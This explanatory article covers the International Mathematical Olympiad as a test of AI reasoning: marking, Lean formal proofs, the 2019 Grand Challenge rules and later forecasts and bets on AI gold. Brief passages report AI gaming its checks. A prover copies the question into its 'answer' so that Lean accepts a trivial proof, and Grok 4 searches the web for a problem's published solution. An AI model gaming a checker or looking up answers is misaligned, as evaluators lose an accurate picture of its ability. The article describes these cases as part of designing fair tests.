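# Olympiad mathematics as a barrier for AI and the path to gold medals

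## The contest, its marking and the two kinds of machine proof

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for school students. Seven countries sent teams to the first one, in Romania in 1959. The 2026 contest, in Shanghai, drew 117 teams and 666 contestants. Both numbers were records, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Team USA takes second place at 67th IMO* (2026). AI researchers have used the contest as a test of machine reasoning since 2019. AI systems first reached a gold-medal score in July 2025 and first scored full marks in July 2026, though none was a contestant.

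### The paper

A country may send up to six students, who must be under 20 and not yet at university. They sit two papers on consecutive mornings, each with three problems to solve in four and a half hours. The problems are numbered P1 to P6, with P4 opening the second day. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), contestants work alone and may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but not books, calculators or computers.

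The problems come from four areas: algebra (equations, inequalities, functions), combinatorics (counting, arrangements, games), geometry, and number theory (the properties of whole numbers). None of the problems requires university mathematics. They are hard because the solver has to find an idea that routine schoolwork does not teach and then write out a complete argument.

Countries propose problems months ahead, and every proposal must be new to competitions. A committee in the host country draws up a shortlist of about 30. The Jury, made up mainly of national team leaders, picks the six contest problems from that list. The novelty of the problems is a large part of the contest's appeal for AI research, since even a system trained on every published olympiad faces six problems that were not in its training data. The IMO's planned order of difficulty, from easiest to hardest, is 1, 4, 2,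 5, 3, 6, so P3 and P6 are usually the hardest problems of their day.

### A right answer and a proof

In the first problem of the 1964 IMO, contestants had to find all positive integers *n* for which 2ⁿ − 1 is divisible by 7 and prove that 2ⁿ + 1 is never divisible by 7. The problem is very easy by present standards.

The first step is to try small cases. For *n* = 1 to 6, 2ⁿ − 1 is 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63. Only 7 and 63 are divisible by 7, and they come from *n* = 3 and *n* = 6. The obvious guess, which is correct, is that 2ⁿ − 1 is divisible by 7 exactly when *n* is a multiple of 3.

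A proof has to cover every *n*. When 2ⁿ is divided by 7, the remainders for *n* = 1, 2, 3 are 2, 4, 1. Each power is double the last, so each remainder depends only on the one before it, and the cycle 2, 4, 1 repeats for ever. The remainder is therefore 1, and 7 divides 2ⁿ − 1, exactly when *n* is a multiple of 3. For 7 to divide 2ⁿ + 1, the remainder of 2ⁿ would have to be 6, which is not in the cycle.

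The guesser and the prover give the same answer, so they would get the same mark in a contest that marks only final answers. At an olympiad the guesser gets close to nothing. In *Guidance for problem captains* (2025), Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, reproduces a real marking scheme for a similar question, which asked for all *n* for which 2ⁿ − 1 has exactly *n* divisors. A correct list of solutions with no argument earned 0 out of 7, while a sound argument with a slip in the final list earned 6. The scheme comes from a US contest that Chen describes as harsher than the IMO, but the IMO also values the argument above the answer.

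This matters most for "determine" problems, where the solver must find a value or set and prove it correct. A machine can be very good at finding the answer but bad at proving it.

### How a script gets its marks

Each problem is worth up to seven marks, awarded in whole numbers, for a total of 42. The host country provides the official markers, called coordinators. Before the contest, they solve the problems and draft a marking scheme for each one, listing the likely partial results and how many marks each is worth. The Jury then approves the schemes.

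Chen, who blogs as vEnhance, was a coordinator in 2024 and 2025 and described the work in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025). His problem in 2024 was P5, in which contestants must find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a snail can cross a grid of hidden monsters. The first draft of the scheme took the team most of a day. The team classified every optimal strategy in advance, which helped because markers write the scheme before they see any student's work. For almost all scripts, the only items that mattered were one mark for the idea behind the easier case of the solution and one for the idea behind the harder case. Most scripts got 0, 1 or 7.

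After the exam, the leader and deputy leader of the student's country read each script, and the coordinators read it separately. The two groups then meet to agree on a mark. The leaders make the best honest case for their students, while the coordinators try to treat all countries alike. Chen repeats a joke calling the meeting an "organized fight", but he finds it much friendlier than that. If the two groups can't agree, the case goes to the problem captain, who leads the marking of that problem, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the Jury. No case in 2024 came close to reaching the Jury. For the host country's students, the leader and deputy leader of the country that proposed the problem replace the coordinators.

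A clean, standard proof takes little time to mark. According to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, the work is in messy and non-standard proofs, where markers have to decide whether the argument holds and then agree on how many marks to deduct for each gap. Polished prose does not make up for a weak step. Chen's *Contest Rules FAQs* (2024), an unofficial guide, tells students that whenever they write that something is easy to see, the marker must ask whether they know why it is true or are bluffing.

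Markers deliberately give little partial credit. By tradition, a script with an essentially complete solution earns 5 to 7 marks and any other earns 0 to 2, while marks of 3 and 4 are unusual. Chen summarises a typical scheme for a two-part problem as "2 + 2 = 7", meaning that either half alone is worth two marks and both together are worth seven. The aim is for a student's total to be close to seven times the number of problems solved, so that partial marks on three problems do not put a student ahead of someone who fully solved one.

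The IMO has drifted from this tradition. In *Against exploitable rubrics* (2024), Chen complained that its schemes increasingly split the seven marks into pieces and add them up, which is more generous. The 2026 marks fit his complaint. On P3, the six members of the US team got 7, 7, 4, 4, 4 and 1, according to the IMO. So a total in the high twenties can come from three full solutions and a good deal of partial credit, or from four full solutions and almost none. The total determines how many problems someone solved only near the top of the scale.

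### How the Jury sets the medals

The Jury sets the gold cutoff, the lowest total that earns a gold medal, after the marking is over. No more than half the contestants may get a medal unless two thirds of the Jury members agree, and golds, silvers and bronzes must be in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. About one contestant in twelve therefore wins gold.

Contestants with the same total score get the same medal, so only certain numbers of medals are possible. Myers (2026) examines the choices year by year in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*. In 2026, half the field was 333 students, and the nearest possible numbers of medals were 313 and 349. The Jury chose 349. Since 2015, the Jury has had a procedure for debating these options using charts that show the numbers of medals but not the scores, so that leaders are less able to vote for whatever suits their own team.

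| Year | Contestants | Gold cutoff | Silver cutoff | Bronze cutoff | Golds, silvers, bronzes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 609 | 29 | 22 | 16 | 58, 123, 145 |
| 2025 | 630 | 35 | 28 | 19 | 72, 104, 145 |
| 2026 | 666 | 29 | 23 | 16 | 55, 105, 189 |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 are in the IMO's *Results*, and the 2026 cutoffs are in the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026).

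In 2025 the gold cutoff was 35 marks, equal to five complete solutions. The official rankings put 26 contestants above 35 and 46 on exactly 35, so the Jury could give 26 golds or 72. One sixth of the medals would have been 53 or 54 golds, and 72 was closer to that than 26. One contestant in the IMO's table lost one mark on each of two problems, scored one mark on P6, and took silver with 34.

The 2025 gold cutoff of 35 was unusually high. Since 2000 only 2005 has matched it, and in 2021 a total of 24 was enough. The cutoff was high because of the mix of problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that a paper normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but this one had only one hard problem. Chen, who normally counts himself lucky to solve a P3 within four and a half hours, solved the 2025 one in about an hour and concluded that the Jury had misjudged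 its difficulty. P6 was very hard, and Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noted that 6 of the 630 contestants got full marks on it.

In 2026 a British contestant won gold with 29 points, scoring 7, 7, 0, 7, 7 and 1 on the six problems. The same marks would have earned a silver a year earlier. When a company announces that its system reached a gold-level score, meaning a total at or above that year's cutoff, the result therefore depends partly on how 600-odd teenagers did on the same problems. The system's marks on each problem are more informative than the medal colour.

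### Prose and code

A machine can write a proof in two forms. A natural-language proof is ordinary mathematical prose, like the argument about powers of 2 above, and a reader judges it. A formal proof is code that a program called a proof assistant checks step by step.

Lean is the proof assistant in which most AI olympiad proofs have appeared. Leonardo de Moura began it at Microsoft Research in 2013, and volunteers have since built a large library of formal mathematics for it, called mathlib. In Lean, the first half of the 1964 problem looks like this:

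```
theorem powers_of_two (n : ℕ) (hn : 0 < n) :
    7 ∣ 2 ^ n - 1 ↔ 3 ∣ n
```

The line states that, for every positive whole number *n*, 7 divides 2ⁿ − 1 if and only if 3 divides *n*. The proof follows as a series of commands, each reducing what remains to be shown. A small core program, the kernel, checks that the finished proof follows from the rules of logic. If any step does not follow, Lean reports an error and rejects the proof. The check is equally strict for proofs of three lines and of thousands, and confident writing has no effect on it.

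The kernel guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to read that statement to be sure it matches the original problem. Small conventions can cause mismatches. In Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0 because there are no negative ones, so a careless translation of a problem with a subtraction in it can be easier than the original, or false. The formal statement in the example also already contains the answer, "3 ∣ n". For a "determine" problem, a person or another program must find the answer before Lean has anything to check.

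A machine that writes its proofs in prose gets the problem in the words the contestants got, must find the answer itself, and can earn partial marks. But a reader has to judge whether the proof is correct, and may miss a gap or be too generous about one. Coordinators at the contest have a marking scheme, a second marker, and about a hundred scripts on the same problem to compare. Other readers of AI proofs may have none of these, and a score from markers hired by the developer does not necessarily carry the same weight as an official one.

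### A few terms for the machines

Most of the systems that compete by writing proofs in prose are language models. A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly. Developers then improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the kinds of attempts that earn a reward more likely.

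Reinforcement learning needs a way to assign rewards. A program can compare a final answer with the correct one, and Lean can check a formal proof. Proofs in prose have no such test, which was long a reason to expect systems using Lean to reach gold first. When OpenAI announced its 2025 score, it stressed that IMO submissions are "hard-to-verify, multi-page proofs" and that its method had to go beyond "clear-cut, verifiable rewards" (quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*).

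The same difference shows up when a model sits the paper. A language model's output involves chance, so it can try one problem many times, and developers call this sampling. The computation that goes into solving, as opposed to training, is test-time compute. Take a model that proves a certain problem in 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

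1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994.

Suppose a model writes 100 proofs for a problem and about five are correct. If the proofs are formal, the problem is practically solved, because Lean will identify a valid one. If they are in prose, somebody still has to find a correct proof among about 95 bad ones. Suppose a second model does this, and that it accepts 95% of correct proofs and 10% of bad ones (invented but plausible figures). It will pass about five correct proofs and nine or ten bad ones, so about two-thirds of the proofs it passes will be wrong. A better verifier would reduce that proportion, but more attempts would not. A human contestant faces a smaller version of the same problem when deciding whether a written argument is complete.

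Developers also differ in what they release. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whose weights are the numbers, often many billions, set by training. Outsiders can therefore repeat its olympiad result on their own machines. They can at most use a closed model through the company's service, and if the company never releases an experimental system, they have only the proofs it chose to publish.

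## The IMO Grand Challenge of 2019 and its rules

De Moura (2019), the creator of Lean, announced a new goal for AI in *IMO Grand Challenge*, a thread on the Lean community's chat forum. The goal was to win a gold medal at the IMO. Daniel Selsam, another founder of the challenge, who also worked at Microsoft Research, answered most of the questions about its rules. When a forum member asked about a reward, de Moura listed glory, awards, "AI legend status" and seven-digit salaries.

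The founders chose the IMO partly for its fame. Selsam explained in Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold* (2020) that he also thought its problems were the hardest that smart people "can be taught to solve somewhat reliably". He wanted the contest to guide AI research as chess had for decades before IBM's Deep Blue. He expected no entries before 2021.

Nobody involved thought the goal was near. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who won IMO gold in 1987 and joined the team, laughed when he first heard the idea that spring. He later thought that a Lean program might solve the occasional problem. In 2020 de Moura told Quanta Magazine that if Lean entered that year's contest, "we'd probably get a zero".

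When Massot (2019) asked in *Team* what the team's members would do, Selsam replied that they were simply people who thought the challenge was productive and would help develop the rules. He offered to add anyone interested.

### Lean in, Lean out

The main rule was the format, which the founders called formal-to-formal, or F2F. The system receives each problem as a Lean statement and must return a Lean proof. The founders wrote on the challenge's page, IMO Grand Challenge, that this format removes ambiguity about scoring. Selsam wanted everyone to accept the scoring system before the test, and he feared that controversy would be hard to avoid afterwards if humans judged the proofs.

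The page originally said, more bluntly, that the format would "eliminate the need for human judges". Johan Commelin, a mathematician who uses Lean, objected within hours in *F2F* (Commelin 2019). He asked whether judges would then be unable to say why they should trust Lean's solution and why it deserved a gold medal. He liked the challenge and said nobody should take his complaint too seriously, but he got three substantial replies.

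Patrick Massot, also a mathematician, objected to the tone. He wrote that some colleagues felt threatened by formal mathematics and that the founders could make the same point less aggressively. Jason Rute, who works on machine learning for theorem proving, thought the page had framed the idea badly. He compared the challenge to computer chess, describing it as an IMO for computers that a proof checker would naturally judge and that would not affect the human contest. Selsam said he was trying to reconcile indisputable scoring with his wish to honour the spirit of the IMO by accepting only high-level proofs. If a decision procedure (an algorithm that settles a whole class of questions mechanically) won gold with incomprehensible proofs, he would probably call that a quirk of the test and not progress in AI.

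Checking by the kernel resolves Commelin's question about trust but not his question about merit, because Lean accepts any valid proof, however unreadable. Rute's comparison avoids this problem, but a gold in a separate event for computers is not quite the medal that students win. Commelin did not object to formal checking. In January 2023 he wrote in the forum thread *Current status?*, which Lacker (2020) began, that ChatGPT had strengthened his belief that he would trust a computer-generated proof only if it was formally verified.

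### Credit, time and openness

The credit rule required that the kernel be able to check each proof within ten minutes, about as long as the founders thought a human judge needs for a solution. Selsam also saw the limit as a guard against brute force. He gave the example of a system that used Sturm sequences, a classical method for counting the real roots of a polynomial. Such a system would have to formally prove every claim involved, and the kernel would have to check all of those proofs within the ten minutes. If the proofs were still too low-level, the organisers could shorten the limit.

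Proofs could use mathlib without its checking time counting against them. Selsam first planned a smaller library containing only the theorems that contestants may cite without proof. Other forum members thought this would be a lot of work for little gain, and he dropped the idea within two weeks. Floris van Doorn, a Lean contributor, could not think of any mathlib result that would help at the IMO but that contestants were not allowed to use.

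The challenge gave no partial credit, since Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. Every total is therefore a multiple of 7, which makes gold harder to reach in some years. With a cutoff of 29, as in 2024 and 2026, four complete solutions give 28 marks and a silver, so a machine needs a fifth for gold. The British student who won gold in 2026 with four solutions and one mark on P6 would have missed gold under these rules.

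A system had the same four and a half hours for each set of three problems as the contestants, with no other limit on computing. The founders gave no reason for leaving computing open. A developer can do more work within the time limit by using more machines. If the work splits up perfectly, 160 machines can do in four and a half hours what one machine does in a month. Rute (2021), in *The Aim and Timeline IMO Grand Challenge*, expected that a team with a two-billion-dollar model would publish good research and that people would then argue about whether it had earned a gold medal.

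The system also had to be open source, public before the first day of the IMO and easy to reproduce, and it could not query the internet. Selsam explained in 2021 that he wanted the winning technology to advance science as much as possible, so others had to be able to reproduce it. He also worried about "test-set hacking", or tuning a system to the problems used to judge it. Publishing the system before a new contest prevents this. The internet ban matters because solutions appear online quickly. In July 2025 Ralph Furman, who was testing commercial models on that year's problems, saw xAI's Grok 4 search the web for the problem statement and its solution.

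### A draft that nobody finished

The founders called the rules "only a preliminary proposal" and never finalized them. Rute (2020) asked in *Is this happening in 2020?* which version of Lean entrants should use, what form the problems would take and whether a system would have to supply an answer itself. The replies settled none of this. A year later, Myers (2021) reported in *IMO 2021* that someone online believed AI was ready for full IMO problems, and Selsam answered "Not this year". He and his colleagues were still working on Lean 4, a new version of the language, and moving mathlib to it. In August 2023, Buzzard confirmed in Lacker's thread that the committee had not done anything in years.

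Selsam had by then loosened most of the rules himself. In 2021 he conceded that the open-source rule might not be feasible if the winner was some organisation's only billion-dollar neural network. He also bet that the committee would declare the challenge won if a team succeeded entirely in prose. By January 2023, in a new job, he called formal proof "the underdog" because it needed a lot of hard human work that few people had an incentive to do, while prose systems improved as language models grew. A later contest, the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, used prose instead of formal proof.

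Joseph Myers, who wrote the medal-boundary analysis, was not on the committee, but in 2023 he listed four conditions for a fair test: the problems must be new and training must end before the contest; anyone must be able to verify the marks; entrants must declare themselves in advance, so that they cannot publish only good results; and independent people must agree the formal statements beforehand. None of these conditions became official either, so whether a given system has met the challenge's rules is a matter of judgement.

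### How to ask for an answer in Lean

The most stubborn technical question was how to write a "determine" problem in Lean. The Lean version of the 1964 problem given earlier contains the answer, "3 ∣ n", which contestants had to discover. To withhold it, the statement needs a blank:

```
def answer : Set ℕ := sorry

theorem result :
    {n : ℕ | 0 < n ∧ 7 ∣ 2 ^ n - 1} = answer := by
  sorry
```

In Lean, `sorry` marks a gap. The solver must replace the first `sorry` with the answer and the second with a proof that this answer is exactly the set of suitable *n*. The intended answer is the positive multiples of 3, but a dishonest solver can copy the set from the theorem into the definition of `answer`. The theorem then states that a set equals itself, and the one-word proof `rfl` is enough. Lean accepts both solutions because it can check that an answer is correct but not that it is informative.

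Rute (2019) asked in *How to help?* what the Lean community could do for the challenge, and forum members were soon looking for a rule to exclude answers that a human marker would reject. Selsam's first draft of such a rule accepted certain formats of answer without inspection, but Van Doorn found a way round it. Suppose a problem asks for all pairs of numbers with some property, and a program proves that both numbers must be below 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰. The program can then answer "the pairs below that bound that have the property". This is a finite list, but nobody could ever write it out, and a human marker would reject it.

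Another idea was to list the permitted building blocks. Chris Hughes drafted a list for real numbers that allowed anything built from 0, 1 and π with the usual calculator functions. Selsam feared that any such list would be complicated and still too forgiving, too restrictive or both.

Van Doorn also suggested putting the answer into the statement, arguing that finding it is not the hard part of a problem. Massot disagreed, saying that even the easy first problem of 2019 becomes much easier once the answer is known. Van Doorn conceded that knowing the answer helps a solver choose an approach. Selsam insisted that the challenge include finding the answer, and he settled on having people inspect every answer. This brought a human judge back into the format, but the judge would read only a definition, not a whole proof. The solution checker of Compfiles, a public collection of olympiad problems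 in Lean, works the same way, verifying the proof and printing the answer for a person to judge.

### Myers's conventions

Myers turned this compromise into a written standard in *IMO Lean formalization conventions*. He had chaired the committee that selected problems for the 2024 IMO and had written Lean versions of the non-geometry problems on its shortlist. His format has the two gaps shown above. He calls it "standard mode", as opposed to "easy mode", in which the statement includes the answer.

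The conventions also cover less obvious ways to change a problem by accident. The formal statement must require everything that contestants had to prove, including both directions of an "if and only if". It must not require the solver to prove anything about Lean's artificial values, such as the 0 that Lean assigns to division by zero. Myers removes comments that explain how the Lean terms match the English ones, because contestants get no such help.

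Geometry problems are harder to state formally. According to Myers's list, 18 of the 32 geometry problems set from 2006 to 2025 needed definitions that mathlib still lacked, such as angle bisectors, arcs of circles and convex quadrilaterals.

Myers (2025) argued in *Suggested formalization conventions* that all entrants in a given year should receive the same Lean version of the problems, just as all English-speaking contestants get the same English paper. One correct translation can be much harder than another for a particular program. Yutaka Nagashima, who was considering an entry with Isabelle, another proof assistant, said in 2023 that he wanted to translate the problems himself because the wording could dramatically change the search for a proof. The drawback of a common version is that a system learns the names and tools of one edition of mathlib and may do worse with another.

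Myers (2025), in *IMO 2025 problem statements*, published Lean versions of that year's problems and wrote that developers who reported formal results without using a common version would deserve criticism for "evading comparability". All five non-geometry problems were "determine" problems, which require an answer as well as a proof. An entrant in easy mode, where the formal statement includes the answer, would have started with a hint on five of the six problems.

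### How much the hint is worth

A prover can get its answers from another program. As Rute recalled in Myers's thread, the developers of AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's 2024 Lean prover, had a language model suggest answers, which they translated into Lean. The prover then tried to both prove and disprove each one, and eliminated wrong answers quickly.

In *Discover and Prove*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler version of this and measured what happens without it. They used two standard test sets that put the answers in the statements: miniF2F, with problems from textbooks and contests, and FIMO, with problems from IMO shortlists. Lean experts rewrote both in "Hard Mode", the paper's name for Myers's standard mode, following his conventions. They also repaired about 15 faulty statements in miniF2F and 20 in FIMO. Most often, the Lean version of a maximum or minimum problem had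 asked only for a bound and not for proof that some case reaches it.

The prover in every case was Goedel-Prover-V2, an open-weight model, which made 32 attempts per problem. For the last column of the table, the language model GPT-OSS-120B first worked out the answer in prose and wrote it into the statement. The other two problem sets are PutnamBench, from a US undergraduate contest, and CombiBench, which covers combinatorics.

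| Test set | Problems | Solved with answer given | Solved without answer, prover alone | Solved without answer, language model first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 244 | 215 | 57 | 201 |
| PutnamBench | 660 | 43 | 23 | 36 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| FIMO | 149 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The fall from 215 to 57 on miniF2F overstates the value of the hint, because it partly reflects an unfamiliar format. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result to the provers' lack of training in finding answers. The prover also often copied the question into the answer, a form of cheating the forum had foreseen in 2019, and the researchers had to remove those proofs by hand.

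On harder problems, the main obstacle was proving the answer, not finding it. The language model found the right answer to 293 of the 340 PutnamBench problems that ask for one, but the prover completed only 19 of those proofs. The other 17 successes in the table were on problems that ask only for a proof.

The small gap between 215 and 201 on miniF2F probably understates how much the hint would help at a real contest. The language model found every answer in that set, but the problems have long been public, and Liu and colleagues could not rule out that they were in its training data.

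## Forecasts and wagers on the date of AI gold

The Grand Challenge never got final rules, but from 2021 onwards AI researchers, professional forecasters and traders made predictions and bets about when an AI would win IMO gold. Most early forecasts put the date well after July 2025, when systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-level score. The forecasters defined the event differently, and the July 2025 scores did not count for some of their questions.

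### A bet without money

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) describes the best-known wager. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been at the 2008 IMO, put the chance of an AI winning gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025 below 8%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, put it above 16%. The AI had to exist before the contest and keep to the Grand Challenge's time limits.

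The numbers come from a November 2021 argument about how smoothly AI would progress. A participant mentioned that the pooled forecast on the website Metaculus was about an 8% chance of AI meeting the challenge by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky doubled that chance to about 16%. Christiano at first thought 2025 was out of reach, and raised his estimate to 8% only after looking through past Olympiad papers and medal cutoffs.

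The stake was "epistemic credit", which Christiano counted in bits. The winner would earn the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two men had given to the outcome. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would earn only log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits, because both men had given a high probability to that outcome. Christiano first suggested that an AI gold should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own, but backed away from this because neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

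Commenters on the post thought 8% was low. One, who had served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a similar contest, estimated that algebraic methods could probably solve both geometry problems, for 14 marks. An easy combinatorics problem and a medium problem in algebra or number theory would bring the total to 28, which is enough for gold in some years. Christiano agreed that many IMO problems are easier for machines than for people, but thought a machine would still fall short of gold on most papers.

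Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the four contests. To avoid later disputes, he defined the hardest problem as P6, unless P6 was geometry, or P6 was algebra and P3 combinatorics, in which case it would be P3. In 2024 AlphaProof solved P6, an algebra problem, but not P3, a combinatorics problem, so under this rule it had not solved the hardest one. It had also run far past the time limit. In 2025 neither gold-level system solved P6. Christiano was right about this prediction but earned no credit for it, because Yudkowsky never named a probability.

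### The 2022 tournament, with a worked score

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was the largest formal exercise to include the question. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters, who had a proven record of accurate predictions, or experts in the relevant fields. AI reached gold-level performance in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% probability and the domain experts 8.6%.

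A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and anyone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On this question the superforecasters scored

(0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

and the experts (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84. Yudkowsky, who won his bet, scored (0.16 − 1)² ≈ 0.71, which is also much worse than a coin flip. Without a gold, the same three forecasts would have scored 0.0005, 0.007 and 0.026, and the superforecasters would have come out ahead.

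An event with a true probability of 8% still happens about once in twelve tries, so one question shows little about who forecasts well. The tournament had three other AI questions that had resolved, on the test sets MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and the forecasters underestimated progress on all of them. Across all four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The four results together are better evidence of a bias, but they are not independent, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them.

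The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual figure was $7.50. Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, the two groups were about equally accurate.

### Dates that kept moving closer

On Metaculus, forecasters predict a date instead of answering yes or no. In July 2025 a commentator posted a tally of past median forecasts for AI gold that appears to follow Metaculus. The median was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 in July 2022, 2028 in July 2023 and 2026 in July 2024. It moved 14 years earlier in the first year and three years earlier over the next two.

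Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) had a median of July 2026 in October 2024, with the middle half of the forecasts running from March 2025 to October 2028. In August 2025, after the gold-level scores, Metaculus still listed the question as open, with an estimate of 15 August 2026. The forecasters had good reason not to move the date, because OpenAI and Google had used closed systems. Their July 2025 result therefore does not count toward this question, although the tournament's forecasters missed it badly.

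A Metaculus question with a looser condition, *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad*, had a median of 21 November 2025 from only 15 forecasters.

### Prices before and after the result

Traders on a prediction market buy shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price can serve as a rough probability. The busiest market on the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet was *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* on Manifold, which uses play money.

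One early trader pushed the market's price down from 58% to 40%. He called the trade a very good one on the merits but complained that it would lock up his stake for years. With hindsight, the early price looks far better than the tournament's 2.3%, but that is probably because traders who disagreed with it had little to gain by correcting it.

The market's page lists a 20% rise with the leaked report of DeepMind's silver-level score in July 2024 and a 30% rise with the official announcement. The price reached 85% by early 2025 but had fallen to 45% shortly before the contest. It jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement.

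A second market fell in the same way. The price in Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, which covered only the 2025 exam, was 77% when 52 people had traded and 43% when 329 had. It probably fell because a year had passed since the silver-level score and no developer had publicly shown a system that was clearly ready for gold. OpenAI's model was an unreleased experiment, so traders had little chance to account for it.

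azsantosk (2023), in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, used real money and a simpler arrangement. The opponent was Michael Vassar, a former president of the institute Yudkowsky founded. The two borrowed Metaculus's conditions, dropped the open-source requirement and named Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, as judge in case they disagreed.

### What would count as gold

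Manifold's market on the bet would resolve to yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, so traders had to guess what the two men would accept. One trader pointed out that any model released late in 2025 would have been exposed to the solutions online, so the result would depend on whether the two men thought the test was fair.

In early 2025 the traders Eric Neyman and AdamK argued about whether the bet should settle if OpenAI's new model o3-mini solved enough of the 2024 paper for gold and OpenAI confirmed that the model had never seen the problems. AdamK thought it should, at least in spirit. Neyman answered that the AI had to exist before the contest in question. On Manifold, Christiano sided with Neyman and said he would judge only by the 2025 contest. Manifold had also opened a sweepstakes version of the market but cancelled it because the criteria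 were not good enough.

Before the 2025 contest Christiano published the detailed rules by which he would concede. They were looser than the Grand Challenge in some ways and just as strict in others:

- **Form.** The AI could write formal proofs in any system or prose proofs of the kind contestants write. People could translate the problems into a formal language, but the translation could not make a problem easier or include the answer.
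- **Marks.** As in the Grand Challenge, there was no partial credit. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, and he did not plan to argue over a 6 or a 7.
- **Time.** The limit was the Grand Challenge's, 4.5 hours a day.
- **Selection.** A company had to choose its system before seeing the problems, and could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best one.

He had also considered what to do if a company didn't report all its times. If it solved P4 almost instantly and gave no times for the problem it failed, he would assume that it split the remaining four and a half hours evenly between that problem and P5, or 2.25 hours each. A solution to P5 would then count if it took two hours but not if it took three.

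He deliberately left a gap in the selection rule. A hundred companies could each try with their own computers, and one success would be enough. If each had an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one gold would be about 63%. In practice, only a handful of developers had any chance of winning gold.

These rules did not require official grading, a published system or a test supervised by the IMO, so OpenAI's score could qualify even though OpenAI had chosen the graders. Christiano conceded, and the market resolved to yes.

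The answer changed when a market added a condition about public access. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required that outsiders be able to run the AI and get gold-level solutions from it, and it resolved to no on 29 July 2025. A similar Manifold question, *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, was at one point priced at 6%.

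The real-money exchanges relied on outside authorities to settle their markets. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year* traded at 30 cents on the dollar at one point. Its rules required the outcome to come from the "IMO Grand Challenge Committee", which was by then inactive, and XTX Markets, the trading firm that funds the AIMO Prize. The AIMO grand prize requires a publicly shared model and a gold-standard performance in a competition that the prize's organisers approve, so a secret model that sat the IMO paper on its own could not win it. Forecasters understood that winning this prize was different from reaching gold standard. In Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023), one set of forecasts put the probability of 2025 at only 17% and of 2028 or later at 35.8%.

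Polymarket's *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025* named the same two authorities and attracted about $1 million in trades. In its last recorded trades, a yes share sold for a tenth of a cent, although two companies had announced gold-level scores months before. Anyone who bought yes because they expected an AI to solve five problems lost their money despite being correct.

Polymarket used the same wording again a year later in *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*, where yes traded at 82 cents before the contest. An unofficial mirror of the page shows yes at about 15% after several systems had scored full marks in July 2026. If the mirror is accurate, traders had read the rules more closely by then.

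### The forecasts compared

The Brier scores below cover only forecasts with a stated probability for an event whose outcome is known. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI made his forecast, shown in the table, shortly before the 2025 contest.

| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Nov 2021 | Gold at a contest in 2022–2025 | At least 16% | Happened in July 2025 | 0.71 |
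| Christiano | Feb 2022 | Gold at a contest in 2022–2025 | 8% | Happened in July 2025 | 0.85 |
| Christiano | Feb 2022 | "Hardest" problem solved in 2022–2025 | 4% | Did not happen | under 0.01 |
| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2022 | Gold-level score in July 2025 | 2.3% | Happened | 0.95 |
| Domain experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2022 | Gold-level score in July 2025 | 8.6% | Happened | 0.84 |
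| Metaculus | Oct 2024 | Gold for an open-source AI | Median July 2026 | Open in Aug 2025 | none |
| Manifold | Early 2025 | Gold at the 2025 contest | 85% | Happened | 0.02 |
| Burnham | Before the 2025 contest | Gold for AlphaProof | 70% | Language models got there instead | 0.49 |
| Manifold | Just before the 2025 contest | Gold at the 2025 contest | 45% | Happened | 0.30 |

### Why most were late, and who was right by luck

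Before he lost the bet, Christiano wrote on Manifold that he thought he had overrated the difficulty of a task in his own field, as people often do, and that wanting to stay consistent with his first guess had kept his estimate low. He added that public progress in AI mathematics over the four years had been close to the 90th percentile of what he expected.

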